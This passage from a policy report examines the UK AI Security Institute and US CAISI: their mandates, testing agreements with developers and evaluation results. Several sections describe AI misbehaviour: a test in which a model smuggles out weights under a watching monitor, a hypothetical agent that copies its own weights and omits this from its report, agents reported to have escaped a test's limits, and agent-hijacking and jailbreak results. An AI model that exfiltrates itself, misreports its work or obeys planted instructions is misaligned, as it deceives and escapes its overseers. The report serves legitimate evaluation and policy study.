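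The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make much worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. Discrimination by a widely used model might meet the first of these criteria. The institute excludes it because ministers decided that it should, not because the meaning of "security" required it.

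### Ties to defence, intelligence and police

The renaming led the institute to work more closely with several security bodies. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, became a partner in assessing the risks of frontier models. The new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. On cyberattacks, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

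In the cyber work, these partners help the institute identify ways AI could contribute to a serious attack, such as one on critical infrastructure. The institute then defines the skills a model would need and builds tests for them. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which required roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. Automated tests are quick enough to run before a model's release, but they often understate what the model can do. So the institute also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly, which better imitates a sophisticated attacker.

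The test for criminal misuse is simpler. Working with other parts of government, the institute wrote requests for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement. Some were openly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. It reworded them to make a large set, put them to several models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. A high share of substantial answers suggests that a developer has trained its model poorly to refuse. The method measures a model's willingness to help but not how much a criminal would gain from that help. It also used single written requests, so it would miss a model that complies only after a long conversation. The institute planned to compare people using AI with people using only internet search, which would come closer to measuring the gain from AI.

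According to the AI Security Institute, its interim director in mid-2026 was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the Dstl partnership. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' weaknesses could endanger the country. The concern is reasonable, because an office that helps the armed forces adopt AI has a reason to find it fit for use. But the government asked Dstl and the institute to assess risks, and it has kept the development of military AI separate, at least on paper. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka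 Narayan in March 2026, placed the development of "AI-enabled defence and security capabilities" under the National Security Strategy and described the institute's work as a complement to it. Outsiders can't fully check how well the separation holds, because the institute withholds some of its methods and aims as too sensitive to publish.

### Research on models that act against their developers' intentions

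Ten days after his Munich announcement, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. None of the examples in the Munich announcement had involved an AI system acting on its own.

The AI Security Institute says it divides its technical work the same way, with one team studying safeguards to counter misuse and others studying alignment and control to counter the loss of human control. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Control means overseeing and restricting a system so that it can't do great harm even if alignment has partly failed. A developer needs at least one of the two to work, and preferably both, so the institute asks whether a model would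 try to cause a catastrophe and whether it could.

Tests of a model's capabilities start with a feared outcome, such as a model copying itself across the internet without permission. Researchers split this into smaller skills and build tasks for each, often with simulated websites and networks. By May 2025 they had a set of 50 tasks on self-replication. In one, a model must do ordinary work and also smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which are enough to run a copy) while a second model watches for suspicious behaviour. Success shows that a model can deceive its overseer when someone gives it that goal, but not that it would choose to, so the institute also studies how inclined models are to act this way.

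In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported grants of up to £1 million per project and £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million and Microsoft gave support, which took the fund to more than £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic was already a partner. Companies that the institute tests therefore help to pay for research it directs, though the sums are small for them. In 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was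 supporting alignment "in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

In September 2026 a House of Commons committee wrote to Narayan, by then the minister for AI, about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July. The letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described the incident as widely reported. In late November the institute's directors wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who asked them to publish their letter. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warns that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement. The directors stressed their uncertainty, but believed that if nothing changed, AI could gain new abilities faster than people learn to supervise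 and restrain it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgment that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for an international agreement on "AI safety" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The prime minister's office was using the word "safety" freely 21 months after the government had removed it from the institute's name.

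### Money, staff and a place at the centre of government

In mid-2026 the British institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, over three times as many as in May 2024. That October, the Treasury promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package gave £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. The government therefore keeps the institute, which studies what AI can do, somewhat separate from the bodies that defend the country against it.

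In July 2026 Burnham broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the civil service, so one department now both promotes the technology and tests it. In September the institute's Jade Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These changes bring the institute's findings closer to the people who decide policy. They may also make it harder for the institute to publish a result that embarrasses the prime minister, although its November letter was not reassuring.

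The UK's AI Security Institute still has no power over companies. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give it binding regulatory functions. In *AI Security Institute*, Baroness Lloyd (2025) replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, later complained in the Commons that the institute's testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, the government had just pointed to its new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. A broader remit alone would not have stopped the images, because the institute can only advise a developer.

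Under Burnham's plans, the British institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One of his four proposed principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The American institute, by contrast, is supposed to resist burdensome foreign rules. If a G20 agreement led to mandatory checks on American companies, the two institutes could be on opposite sides.

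### Canada and the European Union

Canada's institute was still called the AI Safety Institute in July 2025, after Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, so the change was not worldwide. That month it joined the Alignment Project as a partner, supporting the same research as Britain's AI Security Institute despite the difference in names.

The European AI Office works under the AI Act, which requires developers to reduce the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, those classed as posing systemic risk, and to protect them against cyberattack. The office has never had "safety" or "security" in its name, and renaming it would leave both duties in place. The British and American governments, by contrast, can change their institutes' priorities by announcement.

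### Is security narrower than safety?

TechRadar described safety as a slightly wider idea than security, and many critics of the renamings assume the same. If they are right, every security problem should also be a safety problem, but not the reverse.

Suppose a model helps a user break into a hospital's computer network. The British government's 2023 definition of AI safety covers this because it includes deliberate harm, and both renamed institutes list cyberattack among their first concerns. A stricter definition of safety might leave it out. Under the International Organization for Standardization's definition, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a safe system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to damage to life, health, property or the environment. A developer who defined those conditions as permitted use could call the model safe, since the attacker's use was not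 permitted. In this case "security" covers at least as much as "safety", unless it means only protecting AI systems themselves.

A model that deceives its own operator is harder to classify as a safety or a security problem. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent does so but also copies its own weights to an outside server and leaves this out of its report. No hostile user or outside attacker is involved. "Security" usually implies an adversary, and here the adversary would have to be the model, much as a company's security staff might treat a dishonest employee. The British institute accepts this broader meaning and has built a test for almost exactly this behaviour. The duties of the American institute, CAISI, mention covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, though it has published work on agents that cheat on evaluations. "Security" can cover the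 case in both countries, but only the British government has clearly told its institute to work on it.

The British institute's remit has narrowed for less dangerous kinds of deception by models. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell the owner that it has answered every complaint when it has ignored half of them. The British definition of 2023 would cover this because it included economic harm of any size. The case would probably not meet the institute's present criteria unless it pointed to a more serious fault, since it threatens neither severe harm nor national security. Apart from the explicit exclusion of bias and free speech, the British narrowing therefore depends more on how serious the harm is than on whether a person or a model causes it.

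## Work for the Commerce Department: company agreements, standards and guidance

The U.S. institute gets access to unreleased models through agreements with AI companies, and it tries to influence the rest of the industry with voluntary guidance.

### What "primary point of contact" means

In June 2025 the Commerce Department made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The role is mainly practical. A developer may want to know whether its next model could help someone make a nerve agent or shut down a power grid, but the officials who could answer work in several departments, each with its own lawyers and security rules. Instead of approaching each department, the developer can deal with CAISI, which brings in the specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce.

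Some outside organisations had wanted NIST to keep its place in AI policy. In March 2025, when the administration was considering changes to staff and programmes, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to make sure that NIST continued to play "a vital role".

CAISI was never the companies' only contact in the government. The Pentagon makes its own deals with technology companies, and the White House has negotiated directly with the leading AI developers. In December 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. CAISI works on testing and standards,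 but the companies made these voluntary promises to a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence.

The institute can't compel companies to take part, so it has to attract them, mainly with its expertise. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that testing for national security risks has to involve governments, because they have technical and security knowledge that companies lack. A developer also gets skilled attackers who report the faults they find, and a chance to shape test methods that its competitors may later use.

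A federal tester is also politically useful to companies, because one tester is easier to deal with than several state regulators for a company selling the same model in fifty states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said when the company signed its first agreement with the institute that it was important that testing before release "happens at the national level", SC Media reported. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger CAISI as part of a single national system for frontier safety, which would incorporate the approaches of existing state laws.

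### The agreements and their legal form

| Date | Partner | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Memoranda of understanding, since updated | Access to major new models, and joint research |
| February 2025 | Scale AI | Described as an "agreement", probably a CRADA | New tests for Scale AI to run |
| March 2026 | OpenMined | CRADA | Ways to test without sharing confidential material |
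| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Described as "agreements" | Testing before and after release, and joint research |

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such memoranda as not legally binding. Neither company would therefore have broken a contract by withholding a model.

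A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more formal. Under federal law, a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property to joint research under a CRADA, but it cannot pay its partner. The laboratory must protect the partner's trade secrets and can keep some results confidential for up to five years.

Scale AI supplies training data and tests to AI developers. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described the company as the first outside evaluator with authority to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale AI called the deal an "agreement", but it was probably a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), since the company and the institute planned to develop new tests together. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then ask Scale AI to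 run them and choose whether to share the results with the institute or its foreign counterparts. The deal gave the institute no right to see anyone's model, but it offered a way to test more models than the institute's dozen or so employees could manage. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own.

The agreements of 5 May 2026 brought the number of developers with announced testing agreements to five. Press accounts differ on which older agreements the institute had renegotiated by then. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that they were with the three new partners, while MeriTalk reported that they were with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk was almost certainly right, because a spokesperson says in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward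 safety* (2026) that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The updated terms reflect the administration's AI action plan, so the parties probably settled them after the plan came out in July 2025.

The government has not published the old or the new terms, but its announcements give some idea of what changed. NIST's 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, described joint research on "capabilities and safety risks" and ways to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gave the aims as voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and of "the state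 of international AI competition".

The 2026 announcement also mentions testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement did not.

### What a developer provides and what it gets back

Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute was to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The 2026 agreements also cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so providing them may not be a condition of every agreement.

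The fullest description of this access comes from a developer, Anthropic, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company says it gave the two institutes model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. It also gave the institutes "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse harmful requests, to let them measure what the model could do and score how harmful its answers were.

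Besides models, Anthropic shared with the testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. It also showed them the scores each attempt received from its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for harmful content. The testers could therefore tell at once whether a change to an attack had helped. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily. Anthropic describes the American and British institutes' access together, so it's unclear whether each received everything.

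OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two institutes' work separately. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The British institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse, for which it received unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the internal reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor safety. CAISI may have had similar access in its other work with OpenAI, on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. But OpenAI, an American developer, gave at least some of its deepest access to a foreign government's testers, so access seems to depend more on the needs of each project than on the tester's nationality.

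Microsoft's agreement focuses more on methods. The company and NIST are to develop shared datasets, procedures and frameworks for adversarial testing, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail or to misuse it. Microsoft also contributes its research on detecting tampering in models.

In return, developers mainly receive reports of faults and advice on fixing them. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after one of the attacks. Anthropic also valued the institutes' views on what evidence it would need to support its claims about risk.

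### The terms that are not public

NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text. It has not said how long they last, how a party can leave, how many days testers get before a release, or who decides which new models count as "major". Officials from other agencies may take part in the tests, but the announcements don't include rules on what those agencies may do with the results. There is also no public rule for what happens if testers find a serious danger before release and the developer wants to go ahead anyway.

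NIST has also not said whether developers can delay or veto a report. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) linked to the two posts about two weeks later. The companies themselves gave the public the details of the flaws, after fixing at least the most serious ones. Waiting for fixes is normal in computer security, because early publication would help attackers, but a power to delay a report is very different from a power to veto it.

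There are almost certainly some limits on what CAISI can publish. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. A public report on one of those models would have revealed a company's plans to its competitors.

NIST has announced no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The institute could still test that company's products after release, as any customer can, and it could download an open model without permission. It can examine Chinese systems such as DeepSeek's this way. For a closed model, it would lose access before release, the versions without safeguards and the internal documents. The government can also put pressure on a developer in other ways, including export controls and the pre-release review under Executive Order 14409. That review is also voluntary, and the White House finalised its framework in August 2026 without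 releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

CAISI is also looking for ways to test models when a developer doesn't want its model to leave its own computers, or when the government's test questions are too sensitive to give to a company. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing across organisations without pooling their data. In principle, a tester could run an agreed evaluation and see only the results, while the model and the questions both stayed confidential. The project is still research. If it works, developers would need to trust the institute less, but testers might lose the detailed view that Anthropic found useful.

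### Guidance, voluntary standards and regulation

The U.S. institute writes guidance and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Guidance is advice that an agency writes and publishes, often after asking for public comment. A voluntary standard is a technical rule that companies and other interested parties agree on, normally through a private standards body, and that a company is free to ignore. A regulation, by contrast, is a binding rule that an agency issues under a law, usually with a penalty for breaking it.

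A voluntary standard can become binding. A hospital can write it into a contract with a software supplier, or a legislature can refer to it in a law. A supplier that ignored it would then lose the sale or break the law, so companies have good reason to care about a standard's wording while it is still voluntary.

The institute released draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models in early 2025, near the end of Biden's term, according to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*. They covered clear threats to national security, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, and more common harms, such as child sexual abuse material. The draft covered more than the three examples of demonstrable risks in the June 2025 mandate.

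Axios reported in May 2026 that CAISI had later asked for public comment on how to securely deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI already had some practical experience of the problem from its work with OpenAI, in which testers combined ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack that hijacks the agent. Guidance written only for conventional software, or only for chatbots, could easily miss that combination.

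The institute shares this work with the rest of NIST, especially the Information Technology Laboratory. NIST slides from March 2026 present CAISI and the laboratory as two separate programmes. NIST publishes much of its evaluation guidance under the agency's name, so it is easy to give the institute too much credit.

One example is a draft that NIST released in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. A bank and a hospital could use it to build quite different evaluations for their own purposes. Another example is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Such work is useful to the institute's testers whichever office produces it.

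### The consortium after May 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the institute's consortium from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. Its members, which according to MeriTalk include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with NIST. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. The CRADAs cover research in working groups and are separate from the agreements that give the institute access to unreleased models.

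The consortium has six task groups. One will write "zero drafts", preliminary versions of standards for testing AI systems. NIST gathers the views of interested organisations, makes the draft as thorough as it can and submits it to a standards process led by the private sector. Participants can then change or reject the draft, but NIST can still influence the standard by supplying the first text.

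Three other groups will work on ways to assess AI's risks and impacts, on gaps in the science of evaluation, and on templates for documenting models and data. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security, which is the closest to the institute's own priorities.

The sixth group will work with IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community, to study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST has therefore not dropped misinformation as a subject, although it is not among the institute's six duties. But the group's aim is narrower than addressing misinformation in general, since it is meant to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

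### NIST's testing platform of July 2026

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing programme that is not part of the institute. NIST's announcement (2026) attributes it to the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists it among the evaluations that the Information Technology Laboratory manages. Like the institute, AITE tests AI models for developers who volunteer.

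AITE tests models on hidden data to avoid a common problem with public tests, where a high score may show only that a model memorised the questions and answers during training. Outside organisations supply original datasets that others can't access, with a task for each. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data and scores them all the same way. The data providers learn how well leading models handle their problem, and the developers learn how their models compare with others.

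In the first three tests, models that handle both images and text analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme began with results from only one model, according to NIST's road map (2026), which sets out four phases of growth and eventually hundreds of tests. The later phases have no fixed dates because they depend on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

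The road map describes NIST as a "neutral 3rd party" and provides for a public leaderboard with each model's name, scores and margin of uncertainty, so developers who enter AITE know in advance that their results will become public. No such published rule covers the institute's company agreements. The difference is partly justified, because a description of a working attack might help a criminal, while a low score on genomics images does not. But it also means the public can more easily learn how well a model reads scientific images than whether it is dangerous.

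### Can an office that serves industry also judge it?

An office whose job is to help companies may be reluctant to find fault with them, and the institute's description of its work lends this objection some support. In September 2025 NIST said Trump had told CAISI to work with American developers to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". The stated aim is to protect companies, whereas a sceptic would say that the public needs protection from their products.

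The industry also likes the arrangement. Nextgov/FCW reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for voluntary work on evaluation. OpenAI wants the office that tests its models to be stronger. Companies don't usually ask for a stronger examiner if they expect it to cause them serious trouble, but they might accept a demanding federal tester to avoid many different state laws.

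Staff also move between the institute and the industry. By June 2025 Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, was leading work on safety and evaluations at Scale AI (Frazier, Knight and Patja 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). An official who may soon want a job in the industry has a reason not to offend it, though such moves are not improper and few people have the right skills.

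The usual reply is the same as the argument for placing the institute in NIST, that companies show more to a tester that they trust and that can't fine them. The UK AI Security Institute says it works with developers to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Anthropic reports that deeper access let government testers find more complex weaknesses, and that long cooperation worked better than single tests.

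This reply is convincing for security flaws, which both the developer and the public want found and fixed, but much less so when a finding would cost the developer a lot of money. If a test suggested that a company should delay a major release by six months, the company would have a strong reason to dispute it. The institute would have a reason to state its finding gently, because it needs access to the same company's next model. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published don't show what would happen in such a case, since both concern weaknesses that the companies were willing to fix.

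American bank examiners have both trust and legal power, contrary to the reply's further assumption that a tester must choose between them. They see confidential records, talk regularly with a bank's staff, and can order the bank to change its practices. Banks may be less open with them than with a consultant, but examiners don't lose access when they deliver bad news. An AI institute with a legal right to see models might receive fewer voluntary extras, such as live classifier scores, but it could report its findings more bluntly.

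## What the evaluations measured and found

According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, testers evaluating a model for a national security risk, such as an intruder taking over a company's computers, should first decide who might cause the harm and what tools that person already has. They can then look for the obstacle that the model would remove, and measure whether the model makes an attack faster, larger, more reliable, easier to hide or less dependent on expertise.

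### From a threat to a score

NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, gives the fullest public account of how the U.S. institute turns a threat into tasks. The institute, then still CAISI, measured skill in cyberattack with ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model receives the flawed software along with the fix and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for up to 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code.

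A cyber range is a more realistic test. In *The Last Ones*, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The American and British institutes used it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately made it possible to complete the attack. A model that completes all 32 steps can probably attack a small, weakly defended company once someone gives it access, but it might still fail against a bank with a security team.

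Testers then decide which tools a model may use and how much effort it may spend. A model that can run commands and try again will solve more tasks than one that must answer at once. CAISI ran its agent tasks in Inspect, the British institute's software, and limited how much text a model could read and write. The limit on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, was half the limit on CAISI's own programming test. NIST says such limits are one likely reason its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other testers'. A poor result may therefore mean only that a model reached the limit.

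To measure capabilities, CAISI used versions of the American models with system-level safeguards (the filters that surround a model) switched off. The refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed in place, so the scores may still understate what the models could do. To test the safeguards, CAISI used the publicly available versions of the American models. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, as a company hosting its own copy would. NIST warns that the Chinese developers' online services might give different results.

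### Comparing models

NIST combines a model's scores on different tests into one estimate of its overall ability, which separate scores of, say, 40% and 90% don't provide. It uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams, and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of success. NIST finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, then puts the abilities on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

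NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and the Chinese model V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The formula assumes that all the tasks draw on a single ability. That is rather crude for a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, so NIST fitted a separate scale for cyber skills in the later GLM-5.2 report.

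NIST also publishes margins of error. V4 Pro scored 800 points, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 749, plus or minus 46. The ranges overlap, so it is fair to call the models similar. But these margins do not account for a poor choice of tasks or a change in the testing setup. In July 2026 NIST gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench in one report and 24% in another. The difference is nearly three times the standard error in the first report, and NIST did not explain it.

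According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's guidance on statistics distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Policy depends on the wider measure because attackers can exploit flaws beyond the 41 in one browser.

### Uplift

Researchers measure uplift, the gain from a model's help, by giving the same task to two similar groups and letting only one use the model. A model can score very well on a test and still provide little uplift.

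Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of exam questions about making a dangerous substance, while specialists average 60%. Researchers then ask 200 novices to make a harmless substitute. Half have only the internet, and half also have the model. Novices with only the internet have an 80% chance of getting the plan right, then a 50% chance of obtaining the materials, then a 20% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, so about eight in a hundred succeed (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08).

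The model makes every plan correct but helps with nothing else. Success rises by two percentage points, to 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. That uplift is too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance, even though the model easily beat the specialists on the exam. If the model could also coach people through the laboratory work and raise their chances there to 60%, total success would be 30% and the uplift 22 points, with no change in the exam score.

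Trials with people have found large uplift on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four benchmarks, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than novices did with them. The tasks leave out laboratory work, which is the bottleneck in the invented example, so the result does not show a fourfold rise in the chance of making a weapon.

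Ordinary benchmarks are also becoming less useful for biology. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer show what new models can do. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real risks.

The U.S. institute wrote guidance on benchmarks before it turned to uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until the end of March 2026, and NIST released its draft on uplift that November. The institute's published evaluations of Chinese models test each model alone, without a trial of people using it. The lack of such trials matters more for biology than for cyberattack. If a model can break into a network by itself, someone with no skill can get the same result by asking, so a test of the model alone comes close to measuring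 uplift.

### The joint tests of 2024

The U.S. institute, then called AISI, ran its first published model evaluations jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024. They tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, measuring the models' skills in biology, cyberattack and software development. NIST still lists the joint work among the institute's publications.

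Both models are now mainly of historical interest. NIST's trend lines for AI progress begin with o1, because that was when frontier models started to support "reasoning" (working through a problem at length before answering). The tests examined American products that were about to go on sale, whereas the full evaluations the institute has published under its later names mostly concern Chinese models.

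### The DeepSeek evaluation

NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI action plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies.

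The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest on software engineering and cyberattack tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. That December, NIST reprinted many of the scores in its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

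| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyberattack | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyberattack | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
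| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

NIST reported that an American model did as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 at a cost 35% lower on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

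DeepSeek did much worse on security. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. When CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

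CAISI measured political slant by counting how often a model repeated inaccurate or misleading claims associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

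The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which is a reason to care about their faults. The researchers described the findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

### Objections to the DeepSeek report

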